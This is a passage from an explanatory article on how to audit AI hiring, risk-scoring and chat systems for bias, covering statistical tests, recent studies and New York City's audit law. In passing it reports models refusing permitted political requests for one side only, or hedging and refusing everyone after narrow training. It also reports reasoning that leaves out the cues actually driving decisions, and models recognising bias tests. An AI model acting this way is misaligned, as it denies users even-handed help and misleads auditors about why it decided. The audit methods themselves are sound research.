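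The opposite problem arises when a hiring process has several stages. Say a filter passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, and interviewers then hire 14 from each group. The final hiring rates are equal, and under the EEOC's guidelines, officials who see an equal "bottom line" won't usually examine the separate stages. An auditor of the filter should still examine it separately, because its impact ratio is 0.7 (35% divided by 50%) and the interviewers happened to make up for the difference.

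Even clear adverse impact isn't automatically discrimination under the guidelines. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is valid, for example that it predicts job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. This rule matters more for language models than it did for paper tests, because an auditor can rewrite the screener's instructions in an afternoon and see whether the adverse impact shrinks.

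### The rule's uncertain legal position

The four-fifths rule may not remain official US policy for long. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing discrimination law applies to AI selection tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal outcomes, regardless of intent) violate the Constitution because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

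The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not issued one by 7 July. Law360's undated *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal is going to the White House for review. National Law Review adds that the underlying statute would not change, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact. Some cities and states also require bias audits.

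Another objection, from Raman and colleagues, is that a general-purpose model's outputs shouldn't be required to meet the rule's 80% threshold when nobody knows what people will use the model for. They would rather have companies disclose who uses their systems and test those systems in context. That seems sensible for a model on its own, but an auditor of a particular CV screener knows how it will be used, so a simple ratio is a reasonable place to start. Hall recommends starting with simple measures that have known thresholds because people outside the audit can understand them.

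### COMPAS and the choice of criterion

Selection rates do not measure whether the decisions were correct. If auditors can find out what happened afterwards, they can also test for equal error rates and calibration. *Equal error rates* means that the system wrongly flags, and wrongly clears, the same share of people in each group. *Calibration* means that among people with the same score, such as 7 out of 10, the same share in each group go on to do what the score predicts.

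All three sound like fairness, and the dispute over COMPAS's reoffending scores shows how badly they can conflict. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used records from Broward County, Florida, where judges saw the scores when deciding whether to release people before trial. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as "higher risk". Its counts give these results:

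| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, of those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, of those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, of those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher-risk. Northpointe, the developer, relied on predictive value, a coarser measure related to calibration. Higher-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups, and slightly more often for Black defendants. ProPublica's own analysis reports both sets of figures.

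Better engineering would not have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* the predictive value and *FNR* the false negative rate. The false positive rate then has to be:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If COMPAS were improved to have a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups, the reoffending rates in the table would still give it a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, equalising two of these measures leaves the third unequal.

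This is why the auditor has to choose the criterion before seeing the results. The choice depends on whom each kind of mistake harms. Someone jailed because of a false alarm has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge deciding how much weight to give a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone.

The measured bias also depends on the cut-off score. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating, instead of about twice as likely.

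*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters built their two-year dataset, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% when it should have been about 36.2%. The error affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A deeper problem is that "reoffended" here means arrested again. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that bias affects every row of the table except the one for ratings.

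Most hiring audits can't use error rates, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. This is a practical reason selection rates remain common despite their faults.

### Paired tests

A gap in selection rates doesn't show that the system reacted to sex or race, because the men's and women's CVs may have differed in other ways. A *paired test* deals with this by sending the same request twice and changing only a sign of group membership, such as a name. With a CV screener, the auditor would:

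1. Decide in advance which groups to compare and how large a gap would matter.
2. Collect CVs like the ones the employer really receives.
3. Make two copies of each and change only the name, drawing on many names per group, since any single name may also suggest an age or a social class.
4. Send each copy in a fresh session, with the same settings and in random order, so that the first answer can't influence the second and a software update can't favour one group.
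5. Record whether the screener accepted both copies, neither, or only one.

Suppose the auditor does this with 1,000 CVs. The screener accepts 400 under both names and rejects 510 under both. It accepts 60 only under the first name and 30 only under the second. The net gap is 30 CVs in 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

The McNemar test uses only the 90 CVs on which the name appeared to matter. If the screener favoured neither name, these should split about evenly, like 90 coin tosses. The test measures how far they are from an even split:

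χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the screener favours the first name. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 5 points.

The screener accepted 46% of CVs under the first name and 43% under the second. Pairing the CVs makes a large difference to the test. If the auditor had treated them as two unrelated groups of 1,000, z would have been about 1.35 and the gap could easily have been due to chance. The impact ratio is 0.93, well above four-fifths, so a system can pass the four-fifths rule while reacting to names in a way that an employer would struggle to defend. However, a gap of 3 percentage points is much smaller than many people imagine when they read that an AI system "is biased".

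A language model's answers are partly random, so a borderline CV may get a different result when the auditor sends it twice under the same name. The auditor therefore shouldn't report that the name changed the outcome for 9% of the CVs, and should measure the randomness by sending CVs twice under the same name. If 80 in 1,000 decisions flip with no change of name, most of the 90 splits are probably noise, and only the net gap of 30 is evidence about the effect of names.

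Changing one word can also change more than the auditor intended. Raman and colleagues cite a 2021 critique by Blodgett and colleagues, whose "Norwegian salmon" example showed a stereotyping test that conflated nationality with race. Changing "he" to "she" in a CV that mentions a men's football team makes the CV strange, and the screener may be reacting to that. Raman and colleagues consider such tests useful for isolating how a model behaves, but they want auditors to use real data as well, because made-up pairs leave out how people's language and circumstances go together.

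The same design works for quality of service. An auditor could ask the assistant 500 medical questions in standard English and again in a dialect, then apply the McNemar test to the questions it answered correctly in only one version. A speaker of the dialect should write the second version, since a mechanical translation may be unlike anything a real person would type.

### Question sets for stereotypes

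Auditors often use a fixed set of questions to test for stereotypes. One widely used set is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which researchers at New York University released in 2021. It has more than 58,000 template-based multiple-choice questions about age, disability, race, religion and other characteristics.

Here is an invented question in the same style: "A 26-year-old and a 63-year-old attended a training day. Who struggled with the software?" The choices are the younger person, the older person and "can't tell". The story contains no information about who struggled, so "can't tell" is right, and a model that picks the 63-year-old has relied on a stereotype.

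A second version adds the missing facts, for instance that the 26-year-old kept asking for help while the 63-year-old finished early, so the younger person is now the right answer. This version detects models that give the stereotyped answer despite the evidence, as well as models that answer "can't tell" whenever a question mentions age. BBQ also asks the reverse question (who found the software easy?), so that a general tendency to name older people isn't mistaken for a stereotype about them.

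For the version without the facts, the bias score is:

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers other than "can't tell" − 1)

The score is 0 if the model's guesses are balanced or it never guesses, and 1 if it always guesses and always follows the stereotype. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on the other 100, with 80 of the guesses following the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Another model guesses on only 30 of the 1,000 questions but follows the stereotype every time, and scores 0.03. The second model does less harm overall, but the scores alone don't show that all of its guesses were stereotyped. It is better to publish the accuracy and the balance of the guesses separately.

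BBQ's questions are in English and reflect stereotypes found in the United States, so they may miss stereotypes that matter elsewhere. Each question has three options and one right answer, which makes the test easy to score, but most of what people ask a chatbot to do doesn't take this form. A model could therefore answer every BBQ question correctly and still write weaker reference letters for women.

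### Scoring open-ended text

To test the letters themselves, an auditor might have the system write 500 pairs of them, using instructions that differ within each pair only in the candidate's name. Someone then removes the names and pronouns. Raters score each letter from 1 to 5 on how strongly it recommends the candidate, without knowing which name it had.

For scores like these, Hall suggests the *standardised mean difference*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). If letters for men average 3.9 and letters for women 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Whether a small difference is tolerable depends on what the letters are for. In a competitive field, it could keep someone from getting a job.

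Hall also suggests reducing a complicated output to a yes or no where possible. His firm, BNH.AI, audited a detector of deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and a language model that picked out names of people and places in text. Each system either succeeded or failed on each item, so the auditors could compare groups with ordinary tests. A yes or no leaves out detail, such as how bad a failure was. The auditors also needed to know which group each person belonged to, which took a lot of work.

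The raw agreement rate between raters can be misleadingly high because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 10% of the letters as stereotyped and agree on 90% of all the letters. They would have agreed on about 82% if each had marked 10% at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is mediocre. The raters agreed on only a third of the letters that at least one of them marked.

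An automated judge's scoring mistakes matter most when they differ between groups. Suppose 10% of the letters about men and 10% of those about women contain stereotypes, and the judge catches 80% of these in both groups. It also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless letters about men and 6% of those about women. It will then report stereotypes in 9.8% of the letters about men and 13.4% of those about women, even though the true rates are equal. With 1,000 letters in each group, this false gap is statistically significant, and scoring more letters would make the auditor more confident in it.

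The remedy is to have people score a random sample from each group and to measure the judge's errors separately for each group. A single overall accuracy figure would hide differences between groups.

### Repeats, rewording and small groups

Because answers vary, auditors often send each request many times. This is useful for separating a real reaction from noise, but repeats are no substitute for new cases. Go back to the screener that accepted 50% of men and 40% of women, with 1,000 decisions for each. If these came from only 50 CVs per group, each sent 20 times, the decisions within each set of 20 would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 95 independent ones:

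1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

The z of 4.5 then falls to about 1.4, so the result is no stronger than it was with 100 people in each group. The auditor should usually use more CVs and fewer repeats. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a newer method, Conformal Fairness, for checking fairness after release when the data don't meet the usual assumption that cases are independent and similar.

The wording of the request can affect the result as much as the name in it. A screener may show a gap when told to "rate this candidate" and none when told to "list the requirements this candidate meets". For a deployed screener with fixed instructions, the auditor should use those. For a chatbot, where people ask in their own words, it makes sense to write perhaps ten versions in advance and report the range of results as well as the average. If the gap runs from 2 points in favour of women to 8 points against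 them, an average of 3 points against them doesn't show that some wordings favour women.

Averages across people can also hide disparities. Suppose a screener shortlists 30 of 100 Black women, 50 of 100 Black men, 50 of 100 white women and 30 of 100 white men. The shortlisting rate is 40% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants alike. An audit that compared sexes and then races would report impact ratios of 1.0 for both. But the ratio for Black women, and for white men, is 0.6, which an audit can find only by comparing *intersecting groups*, such as Black women with Black men.

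Intersecting groups quickly become small, and selection rates in small groups vary widely by chance. If 300 applicants divide evenly across six ethnic groups and two sexes, each of the 12 intersecting groups has 25 people. Even if a perfectly fair screener gives everyone a 40% chance of selection, the most selected group will typically have about 14 people selected by luck alone. A group with exactly the expected 10 then has an impact ratio of 10/14, or 0.71, and fails the four-fifths rule.

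More comparisons also mean more false alarms. Each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of staying quiet when there is no bias. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests on an unbiased system, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Tests aren't independent if they share data, for example when the auditor compares 11 groups with the same twelfth group. The exact figure will then differ, but the danger is the same. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would need a probability below 0.25% to count as a finding. The paired CV test, at 0.16%, would still meet that threshold.

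The correction makes real gaps harder to detect, particularly in the smallest groups, which may most need protection. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor can name two or three main comparisons before the audit, test those without the correction, and treat surprising results in the others as leads to check on new data. The auditor should also publish the total number of comparisons, because a reader can't interpret one alarming result without knowing whether it came from 3 tests or 300.

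## What have bias tests of current models found, and how far can they be trusted?

In most recent paired tests, changing the name on a CV has had little effect on whether a language model shortlists the candidate. When it has had an effect, newer models have tended to favour women and Black applicants. In other tests, models have suggested higher salaries for men or rated women lower. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what researchers asked the models to do and how they signalled the candidate's gender or race.

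### Shortlisting decisions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Each model played a hiring manager for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and answered yes or no to invented candidates. The candidates came in 24,024 pairs, and the two in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

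GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, although two of those gaps are not significant after correcting for the number of models. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

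Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. The results for OpenAI's models are consistent with this explanation, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap on either measure. But the evidence for the old bias comes from a single 2023 model, and nobody outside the companies can see which part of the training changed the results.

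Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps when they made the task more realistic. The models showed little bias when given CVs from IT workers, a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then added text an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's description.

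The researchers removed the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, a possible cause of the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The gap disappeared when the models were asked to reason before answering, but it came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, the gaps reached 12 points. They reached 15 for some individual combinations of model, job details and instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

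Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the indicated race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning.

It isn't clear why these gaps are so much larger than Gao and colleagues' racial gaps. Gao and colleagues' prompts also named the employer, so the company name alone probably isn't the reason. The description of the culture and the demand for selectivity are more likely causes, and the difference may also come from the models, since the two studies mostly used different ones. The acceptance rate may matter too, because when a model rejects almost everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups. Claude 4 Sonnet turned down nearly every candidate under Karvonen and Marks's top-10% rule, so they had to use an older Claude model for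 that condition.

### Lending and emergency care

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, extended the method to credit applications and emergency patients. They sent 40,726 requests to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and a large Qwen3.5 model. These models were current in September 2026, though several of the developers have since released newer ones. The names signalled White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases.

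None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. Hiring ratings favoured Black candidates by about 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

A null result is only useful if the test could have detected bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added a disparity of 0.5 to the emergency rankings. Their analysis recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish added disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. They could rule out quite small penalties in the hiring rankings, but could have missed penalties of up to 0.13 of a place in lending and 0.23 in emergency care. Each field also had only 12 basic cases, which is little evidence for conclusions about medicine.

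Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off, so their result does not refute Karvonen and Marks. It is still unknown whether adding a page about company culture would produce a gap in the same models.

### Tests that point the other way

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, gave men higher average salary estimates than women. The study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. Each model estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short rationale, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert. The men's average was higher in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1% and 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

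However, the CVs differed in more than the name. The women's versions had a title such as "Mrs", the pronouns "she/her" and descriptions like "understanding", while the men's had words like "technical". When the researchers used identical descriptions for 300 of the CVs, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

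The result is still relevant to hiring, because real CVs and references do describe men and women differently, but it doesn't measure the same thing as a test that changes only the name. The findings also depend on which outputs an auditor collects. The job lists leaned only slightly towards management for men, so an auditor who collected only those would have reported very little. The rationales described women as warmer and less assertive, largely repeating the words the researchers had put in.

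The job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. Adverts written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the models' scores for women, and language that subtly signals exclusion lowered scores for candidates who weren't White. The second effect was large, between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups' scores and 1 means no overlap between them. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group, which real CVs rarely contain.

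| Test | How the model learned the group | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Accept or reject | 2023 model favoured White and male names; later ones showed no gap or the reverse |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Accept or reject, with company details | Gaps of up to 15 points favouring Black and female candidates |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rate, decide or rank, with a minimal prompt | No significant gap after correction |
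| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, memberships, descriptions | Estimate a salary | Men 1% to 2.8% higher |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Explicit label | Score candidates for adverts with different wording | Women and non-White candidates scored lower under some wordings |

The model's age explains only part of this. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both tests that included it, but GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024, still gave men higher salaries, even though no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured men in Gao and colleagues' shortlisting test. An employer that wants to know whether its own screener is biased should therefore test it with its own adverts and instructions, and on the output that recruiters use.

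### Errors that come from the test

Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what each request was for. When the request was to rank four candidates with identical qualifications but names signalling different races, the models described it, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked all four candidates equal every time.

The models also gave tied rankings every time the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they were just as likely to call that a bias test. Equal rankings are a reasonable response to equally qualified candidates, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. This version of the test gives no information about bias in either direction. The researchers had to rely on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications varied and each race appeared equally often at each level of qualification. The models explicitly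 identified only 2% of these as bias tests.

Asking the models whether they recognized the test was also unreliable. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised requests and for 74% of control requests that contained no racial comparison.

Candidates at the top of the list also gained about 0.11 of a place from their position. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings, although the data don't establish that it was reliably larger. An auditor who always put the White candidate first could mistake this effect for racial bias, so auditors need to rotate the order.

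Vohra and Ravikiran also describe an error of their own. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings for Black candidates by 0.32 points, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the test. On shared applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. This mismatch is worth checking for when a small side experiment produces an alarming figure. The researchers recommend using several question formats, planting a known disparity, and checking that every subsample gives the groups the same applications.

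### Political slant

Tests of political bias usually pair requests from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 such pairs covering 150 topics, mainly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether both sides got equally helpful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The study appeared while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

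Claude was grading its own answers, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement suggests that the judges grade consistently, but they may still miss the same problems.

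The set-ups weren't equal either. Claude ran with the instructions from its public app, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that this could affect the scores, though Gemini still scored highest. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to use those instructions, so Claude's score may not apply to their chatbots.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's test on newer models and added two measures. *Sentiment consistency* measures whether a model uses the same tone and framing for both sides. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of Christianity's harms, but when asked to criticise Islam, it refused a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter, more qualified critique. *Helpfulness consistency* measures whether the model engages directly with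 each request.

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |

The judge, which was GPT-5.5 itself, looked for 38 rhetorical techniques and gave each pair one of three marks. A strict judge will therefore give every model a low score, and GPT-5.5's score of 38% doesn't mean that 62% of its answers are biased. The first four models come in the same order on Anthropic's test and on sentiment consistency, so for them the tests differ mainly in how much bias they find. Qwen3-14B, however, has a respectable score on one test and a very poor score on the other.

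Anthropic had already warned that different measures of political bias "might show quite different results". This is a fair defence of its method, but it also means that the 90% scores don't prove neutrality. Scores also go out of date quickly. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test in November 2025, and Grok 4.3 scored 53% in Phan and colleagues' test six months later, because of changes in the model, the set-up or both.

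For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles. A version of GPT-5 graded every answer for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or leaving out one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Those models' scores were already low, at 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced the most biased answers.

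Both companies tested mainly American politics. OpenAI says early results suggest that its categories of bias apply across regions, but the amount of bias may still vary. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write arguments for and against, as well as supposedly neutral text, on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each model's neutral text fell between its own opposing arguments. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, so an audit in English is weak evidence of how the same chatbot behaves in Arabic or Hindi.

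A model may also refuse to discuss one side of an international dispute, which complicates bias testing. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares answers about legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22% and 14% of the pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Leaving those pairs out made both Qwen models look much more even-handed. An auditor has to decide beforehand whether a one-sided refusal counts as bias, and it probably should.

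A simpler approach is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. Asking users can reveal perceived slant that developers' automated judges miss, though an accurate answer can still sound partisan.

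### Tests on real conversations

Researchers wrote the questions for all of these tests. OpenAI also ran its political grader on a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

This figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If one response in 200 concerned politics, for example, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. It would also be 100,000 responses in every billion. OpenAI's post gives neither the sample size nor the share of conversations that were political, so readers can't calculate the actual rate among political responses.

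Real conversations also lack a matched version to compare them with. A grader who sees only a polite refusal to criticise Islam can't know that the model would have criticised Christianity at length. This kind of unequal treatment shows up only when paired responses are compared, so an estimate from single responses is likely to miss some of it.

OpenAI had faced a similar problem in 2024, when its researchers studied whether ChatGPT answered people differently depending on their names. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model, rather than people, look for patterns in the private chats. Outsiders could try the same names on ChatGPT themselves, but they couldn't check the private chats or whether the model had missed a kind of stereotype that nobody had told it to look for. An independent auditor with secure access to a random sample of the chats could have checked both without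 publishing any of them.

### Bias in generated code

Chatbots also write software, which may then make the same biased decision thousands of times. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) gives the example of a function that selects every candidate whose gender is "male" as a team leader.

One study classified by hand 784 pieces of AI-generated Python code from an existing collection of 7,840. About 56% contained a stereotype, 52% gave people advantages or disadvantages because of their group, and 14% used rigid cut-offs. The collection came from tasks designed to bring out bias, in areas such as employment and health insurance, so these aren't rates for ordinary programming. One function, "find_superficial_people", took ethnicity as an input, which may reflect the task more than the model.

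The researchers also found loaded names or comments in all 784 pieces of code, including many that the collection's creators had labelled unbiased. The earlier labels may have been too lenient, but an auditor can't use a category that fits every example to separate good code from bad.

Basha and colleagues then tested whether AI models could find the bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 97% of the stereotypes, though 22% of its stereotype flags were wrong. (Its overall accuracy is 80% in the paper's abstract but about 91% in the results tables.) It did very badly on *proxy bias*, where a neutral-looking fact such as a postcode stands in for race. The sample had only five cases. Gemini found one of them, and about 97% of its proxy flags were wrong. The automated labels for the full collection include 358 cases of proxy bias, most of which are probably false alarms.

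Code is easier to audit than prose in one respect, because an auditor can run it. Giving the team-leader function two candidates who differ only in gender would expose the problem at once. To test for bias through proxies such as postcodes, the auditor would need realistic data on how postcodes relate to race where the software will be used.

### Passing a benchmark and failing in use

Developers often publish bias results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has bias sections on political even-handedness, the BBQ question set and election integrity. None of them tests hiring or lending decisions, so an employer can't use them to show that a CV screener is fair.

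There is good reason to doubt that a low bias score on a question set predicts fair treatment. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research that found negligible bias in benchmark answers but much clearer bias when models gave advice on negotiating a salary. They also cite a study in which models that passed explicit bias tests still relied on stereotypes when comparing two candidates. Karvonen and Marks found a similar contrast between bare and realistic versions of a single hiring task. However, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in a hiring test that included Claude Sonnet 5, so a model that looks fair on a simple test may well be fair elsewhere too, though its benchmark score can't establish that.

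Raman and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers don't yet know enough about how bias in a model leads to harm in a product. The disclosure and in-context testing they propose would help, although both rely on the companies with the most to lose from a bad result.

### Correcting one gap can open another

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to be more politically balanced and found that the results depended on which measure they rewarded. Training for sentiment consistency alone pushed the model towards hedging and refusing everyone equally. Training for helpfulness alone made it argue whichever side the user wanted without restraint. When the researchers tried Anthropic's public instructions for even-handedness on Claude models, they found a milder version of the first problem, with sentiment consistency rising and helpfulness consistency falling by about as much.

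Rewarding both at once worked better. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. In a test the researchers hadn't trained it for, the model also appeared to value the lives of people of different races more equally. So fixing one bias doesn't have to worsen another, but an auditor should measure both biases before and after the fix.

For hiring, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, or *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for text about Black and White people and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that corresponds to race. They did the same for gender. Whenever the model processed a CV, they moved its activations, *v*, to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

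v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here *b* is the position of the midpoint. Everything that doesn't lie along *u* stays the same.

The method reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every set-up, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the CV showed race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution. Deleting names would not have removed that clue. Most of the models performed only slightly worse afterwards, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

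The method requires white-box access, so an employer using a closed model can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks also measured only the models' recommendations. A recruiter may follow or ignore a model's shortlist, and only the employer's records would show which applicants got interviews.

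## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits show?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to impose such a requirement for commercial systems. The published audits reveal more about how a compulsory audit can go wrong than about bias in hiring, where they fell short of their supporters' hopes.

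The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, within the city. An employer can't use such a tool unless an auditor has examined it within the past year, and must tell candidates about the tool. The law defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor calculates impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy.

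The law sets no pass mark for the audits. An employer whose tool shortlists Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants complies with this law by publishing that result, although it may be breaking others. The penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are for failing to audit, publish or notify.

### Which tools the law covers

Many of the audited tools are not generative. They include a model that matches candidates to jobs and a plagiarism detector. The law covers anything derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so it can apply to a fairly simple scoring formula, though not to a spreadsheet or a spam filter.

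Whether the law covers a tool also depends on how the employer uses it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence. The output must also be simplified, such as a score, tag or ranking.

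A language model can meet this test. If a recruiter gives a chatbot 500 CVs, asks for a mark out of ten for each and interviews the top 20, the employer is relying on the marks alone and the law should apply. If the marks count for 30% of the decision and a skills test for 70%, it probably doesn't. A model that only writes a paragraph about each CV probably isn't covered either, because a paragraph isn't a score or ranking, although a slanted paragraph could do just as much harm. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers using identical software can have different legal duties.

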